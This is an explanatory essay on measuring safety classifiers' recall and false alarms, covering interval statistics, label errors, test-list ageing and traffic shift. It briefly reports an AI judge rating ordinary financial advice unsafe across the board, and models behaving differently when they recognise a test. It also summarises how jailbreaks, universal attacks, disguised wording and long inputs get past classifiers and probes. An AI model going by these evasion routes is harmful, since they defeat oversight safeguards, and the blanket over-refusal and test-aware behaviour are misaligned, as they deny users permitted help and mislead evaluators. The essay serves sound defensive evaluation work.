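Showing that a classifier's miss rate is low for each kind of violation takes many more test items than showing it overall. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many test examples a developer needs to certify that a system's error rate is below 10%. The same calculation applies to the miss rate among violating items. If the classifier really misses 5%, the developer needs 179 violating items for an 80% chance of showing that it misses no more than 10%. Showing this separately for 50 categories takes 450 items in each, or 22,500 altogether.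 If the true miss rate is 9%, just under the limit, the requirement rises to 13,407 per category. Few operators are likely to have that many labelled violations, so a true claim with a thin margin may be impractical to prove.

These statistical methods are not new, but *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating such intervals, notes that researchers still mostly report evaluation scores without them.

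### Items that resemble one another

These calculations treat every item as independent, but test writers often work from templates, changing only the chemical or the cover story. If the classifier misses one prompt from a template, it will probably miss some of the others, so the later prompts add less information than the first.

Within-template correlation measures how strongly results from the same template go together. At 0, a miss on one prompt gives no hint about the rest, and at 1 the classifier catches or misses the whole template. For templates of equal size,

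effective number of items = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation. With 500 prompts from 25 templates, k is 20. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 6.7 and the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 75 independent ones. The interval around the same 95% score then runs from about 87.5% to 98.1%.

A correlation of 0.3 between related questions is a reasonable guess when nobody has measured it, but it could be well off for any particular test. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related questions, on three language-model tests. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in 10 languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as large, so the questions provided about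 a ninth of the information that their number suggested. On another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large. For safety tests, Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six tests of whether models recognise dangerous requests and scenes, and found typical correlations of 0.26 to 0.55 between scores within the same situation. This evidence is less direct because correlations between hits and misses tend to be lower than correlations between scores.

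Translation creates the same problem on a larger scale. The multilingual test set that Lenin and colleagues used has 29,053 labelled responses, but these come from 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. About 16.6% are unsafe, so recall is measured on nearly 5,000 unsafe responses from only about 284 different conversations.

Adding templates reduces uncertainty much more than adding variants of existing ones. If the 500 prompts came from 250 templates, with two prompts each and the same correlation, they would give as much information as about 385 independent prompts. Miller advises reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, which takes almost no effort and lets later readers redo the calculation.

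If the correlation between results from the same template is 0.3, 300 prompts from 15 templates provide about as much information as 45 independent ones. A classifier that misses none of the 300 could still plausibly have a miss rate of 6.5%. The testers can't estimate the correlation from a perfect score, because the results don't vary, so they have to take it from an earlier test or assume it.

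### When labellers disagree

The 500 prompts count as violating because somebody labelled them that way. Suppose 25 of those labels are wrong and the prompts are harmless. If they are the 25 that the classifier passed, its recall is 100%. If the classifier flagged all of them, it caught 450 of 475 real violations, or 94.7%. A 5% label error rate therefore leaves a wider range than sampling error did in the same test, and adding more prompts with equally unreliable labels wouldn't narrow it. The 500 also exclude any violations that labellers mistook for harmless.

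Recent studies mostly find that labellers disagree on well over 5% of items. When two labellers disagree about an item, at most one can be right, so if they disagree on 10% of items, their average error rate is at least 5%.

For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, two people judged whether each of 90 responses broke a rule. They agreed on 88.9%, and a model judge agreed with the human labels 86.7% of the time. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports, from a sample of 80, that model judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. These small samples suggest that a good model judge can be about as reliable as an additional human judge, at least when the rules are clear.

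Agreement between labellers is much lower on borderline items. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from a hate-speech test. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 96.3% of the items where the crowd had been unanimous, but on only 71.8% of the others. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel prompts from a public safety dataset, choosing ones that their classifiers gave a 35 to 65% probability of harm. The new labels matched the originals for 72% of these prompts. Borderline items are the most useful for comparing classifiers, but their labels are the least trustworthy.

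Models that replace human labelers also disagree on borderline cases. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot answers about drugs and weapons, and every pair disagreed on 10 to 20% of the answers. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that six model judges agreed more on violent content than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all. Changing the judge could change the measured recall even if the classifier stays the same, so the judge's version and instructions belong in the record.

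Raw agreement can look impressive when violations are rare. If two labellers each mark a random 5% of items as violations, they will agree on 90.5% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A chance-corrected measure of agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. People reached 0.76 in *EUDAIMONIA* and 0.55 on the hard prompts that Ferrao and colleagues chose. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two labellers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had one judge assess the same financial and similar advice in six languages. Its safety ratings matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. Very low values can mislead too, because when positive labels are rare, changing a single label in 100 texts can change alpha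 a lot, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out. It's safest to report raw agreement, a chance-corrected measure and the number of positive labels together.

Developers whose classifier does badly on a public test often blame the labels, and they are probably partly right. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an earlier classifier from the company behind HaloGuard 2.0, describes how reviewers checked 1,420 apparent failures against the company's own policy. They blamed wrong labels for 51.5% and the classifier for 45.6%. In a similar review of 3,107 errors from HaloGuard 2.0's tests, Lenin and colleagues blamed wrong labels for 19.4% and differences between policies for 18.1%, with some overlap.

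Both reviews looked only at items where the classifier and the label disagreed. Wrong labels that matched the classifier's answer stayed in place, so corrections based on such a review can only raise the score. A fairer check would have reviewers relabel a random sample of all the items without seeing the classifier's answers.

Recording why labellers disagreed also helps. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish disagreements caused by misunderstanding the task, by ambiguous policies, and by different values. Better training fixes misunderstandings and clearer wording often fixes ambiguity, but when values differ, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. If the operator knows how often its labels are wrong, it can also correct the recall estimate, as it would for measurements on live traffic.

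### Choices made after seeing the results

If testers try many thresholds on the test set and report the best score, that score will usually be too high. Every score depends partly on which items happened to be in the test, and picking the best one favours lucky results. Suppose the service builds 20 versions of its classifier, each with a true recall of 95%, and tests them on 500 items each. If their errors are unrelated, the best-scoring version will typically score almost 97%, but its recall on new items would be about 95%.

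Neighbouring thresholds flag mostly the same items, so choosing one threshold usually inflates the score less. Lenin and colleagues chose the two thresholds for HaloGuard 2.0 on the same six tests they used to report its performance. To check how much this had helped, they split each test in half, chose the thresholds on one half and scored the classifier on the other. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. They also found that a separate threshold for each test would have added about three points, presumably because each threshold could then fit the quirks of a smaller set. A deployed classifier couldn't use those thresholds, because real requests don't come labelled with the test they resemble.

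Splitting the six tests in half doesn't make either half independent of the classifier's development. Before the last round of training, the team collected errors on these tests, sorted them into types and generated new training examples of each type. They screened out copies and near-copies of test items, but the new examples still covered the kinds of mistake found in both halves. The classifier's average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6 after this training. Some of the gain is surely real, but measuring how much would require a test that nobody had used during development.

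An operator can set a threshold so that the classifier flags 475 of 500 test items. The operator has then chosen the 95% recall, so it needs testing on other items. Priye and colleagues say that before drawing the final sample, the developer must settle how the system scores items, which groups will get separate results, the order in which to try thresholds, and the population that the sample comes from. Dates in the record let a later reader check that these decisions came first.

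### What the interval leaves out

An operator can measure all of these uncertainties and reduce them by collecting more items, writing more templates, adding labellers or holding back a fresh test set. Whether the test items resemble real traffic is a different kind of uncertainty. Miller's formulas treat the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger, unseen population. If contractors wrote the test, that population is roughly the prompts they might have written, and the interval describes recall on those prompts. Doubling the number of prompts would narrow the interval, but the recall figure might still be wrong for real traffic, and this doubt grows as the test ages.

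With the same thresholds, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 6.4% of the unsafe responses in one public test and 30.1% in another. The Wilson intervals are 2.8% to 14.1% for the first figure and about 25% to 36% for the second, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap. A reader who saw only one of these intervals could not have predicted the other result. An operator whose test items come from several sources should report recall for each source, because an average depends on how many items each source supplied.

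A test result can also be precise even when the test measures the wrong thing. Barrios and Barrios found that in one of the image tests they audited, the unsafe images tended to be larger than the safe ones. A rule that used only image size labelled 82.3% of cases correctly (interval 78.9% to 85.5%), matching or beating six of the seven commercial models they tried. The interval is sound, but the rule would be useless for detecting unsafe images elsewhere.

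The operator therefore has to record the resemblance to real traffic as an assumption with its own trigger.

### A result that a later reader can check

Here is how the invented service might record its test. All the details are illustrative.

> On 14 September 2026, version 3.2 of the prompt classifier flagged 475 of 500 violating prompts (95%) at a threshold of 0.62. Engineers had chosen the threshold on 4 September using other prompts, and nobody changed it or the classifier after seeing these results. The classifier scored each prompt without the rest of the conversation. Four contractors wrote the prompts in English in August, with about 20 for each of 25 templates based on misuse that the company found between January and June 2026. Two trained reviewers separately labelled 560 candidate prompts under version 7 of the misuse policy (dated 1 August 2026, copy attached), without seeing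 the classifier's scores. They agreed that 500 were violating and 20 harmless. The test leaves out the 40 they disagreed about, of which the classifier flagged 26. Counting all 40 as violations would lower recall to 92.8%. If the prompts were independent, the 95% interval for recall would be 92.7% to 96.6%, but results within a template had a correlation of 0.3, which widens the interval to about 87.5% to 98.1%. The test therefore does not establish that recall is at least 95%. The interval also does not cover differences between these prompts and current misuse, and the company has not tested other languages, images, or requests that a user spreads over several prompts. The result expires on 14 December 2026, or sooner if the classifier, the threshold or the policy changes, or if, in any month, more than 10% of the violations that the company finds without using the classifier's flags fit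 none of the 25 templates.

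## What fixed test lists can and cannot show

The record above has an expiry date because the 500 prompts stay the same while misuse changes. Those prompts are a static test list, a fixed set of items with known labels that testers reuse to score a classifier. A classifier that flags 99% of the violating items on such a list may not flag about 99% of the violations in live traffic. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, calls it "very difficult" to make sure that results mean much outside the settings tested. He was talking about tests of AI models, but classifiers have the same problem, and for classifiers we can say fairly exactly what must be true for the score on the list to match the rate in live traffic.

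### From the list score to recall in use

Suppose violations come in several kinds, and the classifier's recall on them is r₁, r₂ and so on. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each kind among current violations, then

recall in use = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The list score has the same form, but with the list's own shares in place of w₁ and w₂. The two figures can be relied on to agree only under these premises:

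- The list covers every kind of harm that users attempt.
- Its items keep the real-world mix.
- Nobody trained the classifier on the list.
- Attackers do not adapt to the classifier.
- The policy stays the same, so the labels are still right.

Take a classifier that catches 99% of violations both on its list and in use. Then 20% of violating traffic becomes a new kind, on which recall is 60%:

recall in use = 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% = 91.2%

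The classifier would still score 99% if the operator reran the list every night, because neither the list nor the classifier has changed. But out of 1,000 violations a day, the classifier now misses 88 instead of 10.

### Whether the list covers the harms

Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections gives several scores for one system on fixed lists of questions. Before release, Anthropic ran its candidate classifiers on these lists and counted a question as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

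| Test set | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a public test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Questions from an internal trial about planning an attack | 100% |
| About 10,000 variants of 25 harmful biology questions, made with known jailbreaks | 99.7% |

Anthropic did not expect a score of 100% on the public sets, whose creators left out the most dangerous questions because publishing them would be risky. The 64.6% score is not a measure of recall, which would require someone to go through WMDP and decide which questions the policy forbids. If the policy forbade half of them, a perfect classifier would score 50%, and a score of 64.6% would include many false alarms. Public tests in this field will probably always lack the most dangerous questions.

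The internal questions are closer to what Anthropic worries about, and the classifiers blocked all of them. But the company that ran the trial also decided what the classifiers should block. If it had overlooked some route to a weapon, that route could easily be missing from both the trial questions and what the classifiers were designed to block.

The 99.7%, which looks like the strongest result in the table, doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on every question. About 30 of the 10,000 variants got through. If the set consisted of 400 jailbreak methods applied to each of the 25 questions, a universal jailbreak would account for only 25 of those 30. Anthropic doesn't break the failures down by method, so the actual failures may look nothing like this. But an attacker can pick the method that works best, so testers should report the worst result for any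 one method next to the average.

In Anthropic's bug bounty and other red-teaming, people found several ways to extract information the classifiers should have blocked. Most, but not all, of the answers were much worse than an unguarded model's. Anthropic said it had effective fixes for the weaknesses.

Some test makers state their gaps openly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores AI models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same subjects. Its first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as manipulation, and defers non-consensual sexual imagery to a later version. That's a reasonable start, but a platform worried about such imagery would learn nothing about it from this version.

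### Whether the items keep their real-world mix

Adding the new kind of violation to the list doesn't by itself fix the score. Suppose the list in the example has 500 items, and the operator adds 20 of the new kind. The classifier catches 495 of the old items and 12 of the new ones, for a score of 97.5%. The true figure is still 91.2%, because the new kind makes up 20% of violations but less than 4% of the list. If the operator knew each kind's current share of violations, they could get the right figure by scoring each kind separately and weighting the scores by those shares.

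Many public tests give every category equal weight. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that MLCommons, an AI benchmarking organisation, published in October 2026. The test covers eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, but no separate safety classifiers. The team sent each model 24 harmful prompts for each of 11 hazards, 264 in total, and then sent versions altered with known jailbreaks. A group of AI judges decided which answers were unsafe.

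The models gave unsafe answers to the unaltered prompts 11.08% of the time. The rate was 20.31% for sexual content and 1.56% for violent crime. The overall rate would therefore be almost twice as high for a service whose violating requests were mostly sexual, and about a seventh as high if they were mostly about violent crime.

The seed prompts within each hazard aren't a random sample either, as Maple and colleagues warn. The team kept prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least 2 of 12 models, ranked them by how many models had answered safely, and had two reviewers pick clear, short ones that were easy to transform. This selection makes sense for measuring what a jailbreak adds, because a jailbreak can't add anything to a prompt that every model already answers. It is much less suitable for estimating how often real requests succeed.

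### Whether anyone trained on the list

A classifier trained on test items can recognise them without being any better at catching other violations. Evidence from capability tests suggests that this happens with language models. *Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for engineers, reports that GPT-4o and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored sharply lower on programming problems published after the models' release or training cutoff. Developers can search the training data for copies of test items, but these searches miss paraphrases.

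A classifier's test score can rise even if its developers don't copy any test items into its training data. HaloGuard 2.0's developers, for example, trained it on new examples of the errors it had made on its tests. This is a good way to improve a classifier, but those tests are then no longer an independent check on it.

Maple and colleagues point out that once a test list is published, developers can train on its prompts and tune their models to score well with public judges. They also cite BenchRisk, an analysis which found that most public benchmarks have almost no useful lifetime by its measure of longevity.

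### Whether attackers adapt

In the MLCommons test, known jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The difference, 7.57 percentage points, is the benchmark's "resilience gap". The gap was widest for violent crime, where the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. Violent crime had looked like the best-protected hazard on the unaltered prompts, based on 3 unsafe answers out of 192, but under attack it was about as bad as the others.

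Three of the eight models had negative gaps, which means they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations and can't tell which is right:

- The model didn't understand the altered prompt, so its answer was harmless by accident.
- The judges failed to recognise an unsafe answer in an unusual format.
- The model had learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refused whatever was inside it.

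A safety classifier could also get a good score by recognizing the form of the harmful test requests instead of their content. It would then flag harmless text in the same form, and it might miss a harmful request in a form that wasn't in its training data. Testers can check for this by putting harmless requests in the same forms and counting the false alarms.

On 859 answers with human labels, the judges passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because judges who flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, twice the rate they did report. Presumably the labelled answers were harder to judge than most. So the test of the judges has the same weakness as other fixed lists, because its error rates didn't carry over to other items. Maple and colleagues say that readers shouldn't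 take the absolute rates as precise.

The benchmark used only known jailbreaks and tried each in a single message. Real attackers can keep trying and learn from what fails. In a public challenge on an earlier version of its classifiers, Anthropic set eight questions about chemical weapons and gave participants feedback on their answers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours each. People needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question, and the four who finished spent at least three more hours on the last. These results are fairly reassuring about the classifiers, but a fixed list could not have produced them, because its prompts stay the same after a refusal.

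Lists of single prompts also leave out what happens later in a conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warned in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that a model may handle a first message well and go wrong by the fifth. According to Business Standard, Anthropic addresses this by having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate. An operator could score a classifier similarly, by counting a conversation as missed if any violating content gets through.

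A drawback of simulated conversations is that no two runs are alike. If version 4 of a classifier does better than version 3, it may simply have had easier conversations. Testers would need many conversations per version to tell whether it had improved, whereas with a fixed list they can give both versions exactly the same items.

### Whether the policy stays the same

Whether a label is correct depends on the version of the policy. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it meant to allow many requests that the classifier had previously blocked. On a test list labelled under the old rules, some of those newly allowed requests would count as misses, and recall would appear to fall. If a policy becomes stricter instead, the old list contains items marked harmless that the classifier should now flag, and those correct flags count as false alarms.

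Relabelling everything after each policy change takes a lot of work, which the MLCommons method can reduce. For most hazards, raters give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. A separate rule turns these scores into a verdict, and at present a 2 on either makes the answer violating. Maple and colleagues can change this rule without having anyone reread the answers. An operator could store the reasons for its labels in a similar form, but this works only when the new policy depends on things the raters recorded. A rule about the user's age, for example, would still require going back to the items.

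### What a fixed list does well

Fixed lists are still the easiest way to find out that a change has broken something. In its advice on testing AI agents, Anthropic says that building without a test suite tends to stop working once a product is in use and people report that it feels worse after a change. A classifier needs a test suite even more, because hardly anyone reports what it misses. If a fixed list had been run nightly, the reasoning models that ran out of tokens and returned no valid score would have failed it on the first night.

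A fixed test list can also reveal that a classifier isn't running, provided somebody sends the items through every route to the model. Anthropic was already checking whether different cloud platforms blocked the same prompts during the months when its biological-weapons classifiers were off for the human-feedback platforms. Sending a few dozen of those prompts through the feedback platforms would probably have exposed the gap.

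Fixed lists are particularly good for comparing versions of a classifier. Suppose the old version flags 475 of 500 violating items and the new version flags 465. If each were tested on a separate sample of 500, two equally good versions would differ this much by chance about 18% of the time. If both are tested on the same 500 items, the tester can look only at those where they disagree. Say the new version misses 12 items that the old one caught and catches 2 that the old one missed. If the items are independent, chance would produce a split that lopsided only about 1.3% of the time.

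Anthropic made a comparison of this kind before its 2025 release, using successful jailbreaks from a bug bounty on an early version of the classifiers. Its previous system blocked 93.1% of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. This is decent evidence that the new system was better against those attacks, and it helps to offset the worry that the deployed classifiers were smaller. But the participants were trying to beat the early version, so the collection contains no attacks designed to beat the new one.

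Other people can also repeat a test that uses a public list. Four of the five parts of the Artificial Analysis index are public evaluations, so someone who doubts a score can check much of the work. They also need to know what each score includes, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. A closed model's lead may therefore come partly from a safety classifier in its maker's service.

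### Four ways to keep a list useful

Testers have several remedies for an ageing list. Each repairs some of the premises, and most make scores harder to compare.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves | Cost to comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the list secret | Training on the test | Items still age, and the mix may be wrong | Versions stay comparable, but outsiders can't repeat the test |
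| Replace items regularly | Training on the test; new kinds of harm, if testers look for them | The mix may still be wrong | Scores on old and new lists don't compare directly |
| Test only on items newer than the training data | Direct training on the test | Attackers' response to the new version | Versions with different cutoffs share fewer valid items |
| Draw items from live traffic | Mix, coverage and some adaptation | Violations that nobody found | Items change with traffic, and privacy usually prevents publication |

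**Secret lists.** Maple and colleagues don't publish the attacks in their benchmark, partly to stop developers from tuning models to them and partly to avoid helping people misuse models. The secrecy is only partial for now, because the original prompts come from a public practice set. Readers have to trust the testers about what remains secret. After running the benchmark, the team noticed that one of the tested models had helped generate prompts for one of the attacks, which may have made that model look weaker than it is. The team disclosed this, but an outsider with only the published scores would have had little chance of finding it. Giving auditors controlled access restores some of the outside scrutiny that secrecy prevents.

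Keeping the prompts secret also limits which systems an outside tester can test. The MLCommons team left out closed models partly to control who kept copies of the prompts. An operator testing its own classifier doesn't have this problem, but its engineers may want to read the failures, and once they train the classifier on those failures, the list is much less secret.

**Rotating lists.** New items can make a test list useful again after it has become too familiar or too easy. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes new and harder tests of the model's safeguards. But fresh prompts generated from old templates only reword the same kinds of violation, so they prevent memorisation without widening coverage.

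Replacing the list also means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. MLCommons reported a resilience gap of 19.8 points in its version 0.5 release and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from this that models had become much harder to jailbreak, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges all changed between the releases.

Operators can avoid this problem by running the old and new lists side by side at least once. Suppose version 3 of a classifier scores 96% on the old list and 90% on the new one, and version 4 scores 92% on the new one. Version 4 is two points better on the new list, but someone who compared only the headline scores of 96% and 92% would see a four-point fall. The operator has to keep version 3 in working order to test it on the new list.

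In a split by date, testers train the classifier on older items and test it on newer ones to simulate future attacks. Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise in half by time. It trained on variations of the first half and tested on the second, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. A random split would probably have produced an even lower rate, because attempts one person made in one afternoon would have ended up in both halves.

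This is good evidence that training on past attacks helps against similar later ones. But the people who wrote the second half were not facing the retrained classifier, so the result doesn't measure how they would have responded to it. Retraining also raised the false-positive rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

A comparison between two versions is fair only on items newer than both training sets. That may leave few items, and *Large Language Models* notes that scores on such subsets can be noisy.

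Real violations from live traffic have wording and variety that contractors find hard to invent. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has begun to base some test scenarios on real internal transcripts to make tests of its models more realistic. Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Such scenarios have realistic details, but they reproduce the mix of live traffic only if testers sample them for that purpose.

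The violations in the sample also have to come from a source other than the classifier's own flags, or the classifier will score close to 100% no matter how many violations it misses. Even a carefully drawn sample becomes outdated as users and attackers change their behavior, so the operator has to keep drawing new ones.

Since no single list can stay both fixed and current, an operator is probably best off with two, plus people who attack the latest version. It can freeze one list and run it on every version and route. Each quarter it can draw a second list of, say, 200 recent violations found without the classifier's flags, label them under the current policy and report that score separately. In the example where a fifth of violations became a new kind, the classifier would still score 99% on the frozen list but catch only about 182 of the 200 recent violations, or 91%.

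## When changing traffic makes a classifier worse

The classifier in that example does worse on recent violations because a fifth of them are of a new kind. Other changes in traffic leave a classifier as good as before. An operator who can't distinguish these two kinds of change may retrain a classifier that still works or keep using one that doesn't.

### Three things that can change

Let x be an item and y its correct label, violating or harmless. The traffic of any period has a joint distribution of items and labels, which splits in two ways:

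P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each item x turns up, and P(y | x) is the chance that item x has label y. P(y) is how common each label is, so P(violating) is the prevalence of violating items. P(x | y) is how often each item turns up among those with label y. A distribution shift is any difference in P(x, y), the joint distribution of items and labels, between the test set and current traffic.

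In a change of inputs, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose 1% of the invented service's harmless exchanges are about biology, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of those and 0.3% of the rest. Its false-positive rate is then about 0.5%. If exam season doubles the share of biology, the rate rises to about 0.7%, adding nearly 20,000 false flags a day. If the share of football questions doubled instead, the rate would barely change.

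A false-positive rate of 20% on one subject is plausible. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), linear probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

When only prevalence changes, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. After a terrorist attack, for example, ten times as many people on a platform might post praise for terrorism, in much the same words as before.

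The relation between input and label, P(y | x), changes when the same input becomes more or less likely to violate the policy. For example, drug dealers on a marketplace might start listing pills as "spare festival wristbands". People selling real wristbands use the same words, but many listings with those words now violate the policy.

To see what each change does to the error rates, let F(x) be 1 if the classifier flags item x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

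recall = Σ P(x | violating) × F(x)

and the false-positive rate is the same sum with P(x | harmless). Prevalence appears in neither sum, so a pure change in prevalence can't alter recall or the false-positive rate. A change in inputs alters them only if it moves traffic towards items that the classifier judges unusually badly or unusually well. A change in the relation moves items from one sum to the other. When the wristband listings become violations, the classifier's correct passes turn into misses.

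Real events often mix these changes. A terrorist attack may bring more violations, new slang and a lot of alarmed but harmless discussion in the same week.

### Shift without degradation

Degradation means a fall in recall or a rise in the false-positive rate. The invented service shows that the size of a shift in traffic can differ greatly from the amount of degradation. In the middle column below, ten times as many exchanges violate the policy. In the right-hand column, the number of violating exchanges stays the same, but the classifier's recall falls to 60%.

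| Per day | Before | Violations rise tenfold | Recall falls to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating exchanges | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 950 | 9,500 | 600 |
| Misses | 50 | 500 | 400 |
| False flags | 49,995 | 49,950 | 49,995 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Precision | 1.9% | 16.0% | 1.2% |
| Share of traffic flagged | 0.509% | 0.595% | 0.506% |

A tenfold rise in violations doesn't change the classifier's error rates, but it raises the share of flags that reviewers find correct from 1.9% to 16%. Anyone who judges the classifier by its precision will think it has improved, even though the service lets through 450 more violations a day.

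Nothing is wrong with the classifier, so retraining it wouldn't be the natural response. But the operator might well want a lower threshold. Raising recall by one percentage point used to catch 10 more violations a day. At the new prevalence it catches 100 more, for about the same number of extra false flags.

When recall falls to 60%, the service misses eight times as many violations but produces only 350 fewer flags a day, not much more than the usual random variation of about 225. Over a month, that variation would mostly average out, and a steady loss of 350 would be noticeable if nothing else changed. But the total would fall by the same amount if the false-positive rate dropped from 0.5% to 0.4965%. In the example above, exam season raises the total by more than fifty times as much.

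### Where the shifts come from

Some causes of shift are particular to safety classifiers. The clearest is a rewritten policy, which changes P(y | x) on a date the operator knows, even though users keep sending the same things. For example, Anthropic narrowed its biology rules for Fable 5.

Attackers change their behavior without warning. They also settle on the changes that hurt the classifier most, since they keep the disguises that get through and drop the rest. Because violations are rare, these changes hardly affect the traffic as a whole. If half of the invented service's violators adopted a new disguise, 500 exchanges out of 10 million, or 0.005%, would look different. A good disguise also uses text that used to be harmless, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents.

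New languages and new products change the inputs, sometimes drastically. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers from January 2026, reports that when Google DeepMind moved probes from short inputs to long ones, standard linear probes that average the activations over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in the long inputs. The averaging probably explains most of this, because 200 harmful tokens in a document of 20,000 contribute only 1% of the average. A company that starts letting users upload whole books could therefore lose nearly all its recall on those uploads without changing the classifier.

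Google DeepMind's best redesign takes averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the same attacks, although the developers hadn't trained it on any long inputs. A developer who foresees a shift in traffic can therefore sometimes build a classifier that keeps working after it, so it helps to ask what products are coming before choosing a design.

### Why unlabelled traffic can't reveal a changed label

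In the wristband example, the marketplace might get 200 wristband listings a day in May, all genuine. If dealers replace the genuine sellers in June but copy their words, prices and posting times, and the volume stays at 200 a day, then P(x) is the same in both months and only P(y | x) has changed.

A monitor that receives listings without labels applies some rule to a sample of n listings. Let A be 1 if the rule raises an alarm on that sample and 0 if it doesn't. If the listings are independent, the chance of an alarm is

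P(alarm) = Σ P(x₁) × … × P(xₙ) × A(x₁, …, xₙ)

where the sum runs over all possible samples. The labels don't appear anywhere in it, so the chance is the same in May and June whatever the rule is. If the operator has tuned the monitor to give a false alarm in 1% of ordinary months, it will also raise an alarm in 1% of the months when dealers have taken over. Cleverer statistics can't help, and neither can more data of the same sort.

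The argument holds only if the inputs look the same in everything the monitor receives. In practice, dealers would probably post more listings than the genuine sellers did, or post from newer accounts, and a test for change might detect that. An operator can detect more of these changes by recording more about each item. But the test shows only that the traffic has changed, so someone still has to label some listings to find out that they are now selling pills. If the policy is rewritten instead, the inputs can stay identical, and recording more about them would not help.

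### What reweighting can repair

If P(x) has changed and P(y | x) hasn't, an operator can often correct an old test result without any new labels. The method is to weight each test item by how much more common its kind has become:

weight(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

In exam season, each harmless biology item gets a weight of 2 because biology's share of harmless items has risen from 1% to 2%. Every other harmless item gets a weight of 0.98/0.99. The reweighted test gives the correct false-positive rate, about 0.7%. For a change in prevalence, the weights are P_new(y) / P_old(y), where y is the item's label, and recomputing precision from the new prevalence is equivalent.

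If only the relation between inputs and labels has changed, P_new(x) equals P_old(x), so every weight is 1 and reweighting gives the old result again. Reweighting also fails on kinds of items that the test never contained, such as text in an untested language, because it can only change the weight of items already in the test.

Priye and colleagues measured the drawbacks of such repairs. Their figures come from sorting requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants, and may not carry over to a safety classifier. The system acts on a request only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of requests it acts on, and the goal is to sort at least 90% of those correctly.

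Even when reweighting can correct for a shift in traffic, operators must choose between acting on fewer requests and being wrong more often. A simulated change in prevalence raised the share of requests that fit no category from 6.25% in the evaluation pool to 30%. With the old thresholds, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the true proportions restored it to 93.5%, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests. Operators would normally have to estimate the proportions. With estimates, the system acted on 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

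They changed the relation by turning some of the confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting couldn't help, because the requests themselves hadn't changed. With 5% of those answers made wrong, fresh labels brought precision back to 91.3%, at 51.7% coverage. With 10%, the procedure couldn't certify any threshold in any repetition, so the system stopped acting altogether. This was almost inevitable, because if a tenth of even the most confident answers are wrong, hardly any threshold can guarantee fewer than 10% errors. The fresh labels correctly showed that the system no longer met its target, and the next step would have been a better classifier.

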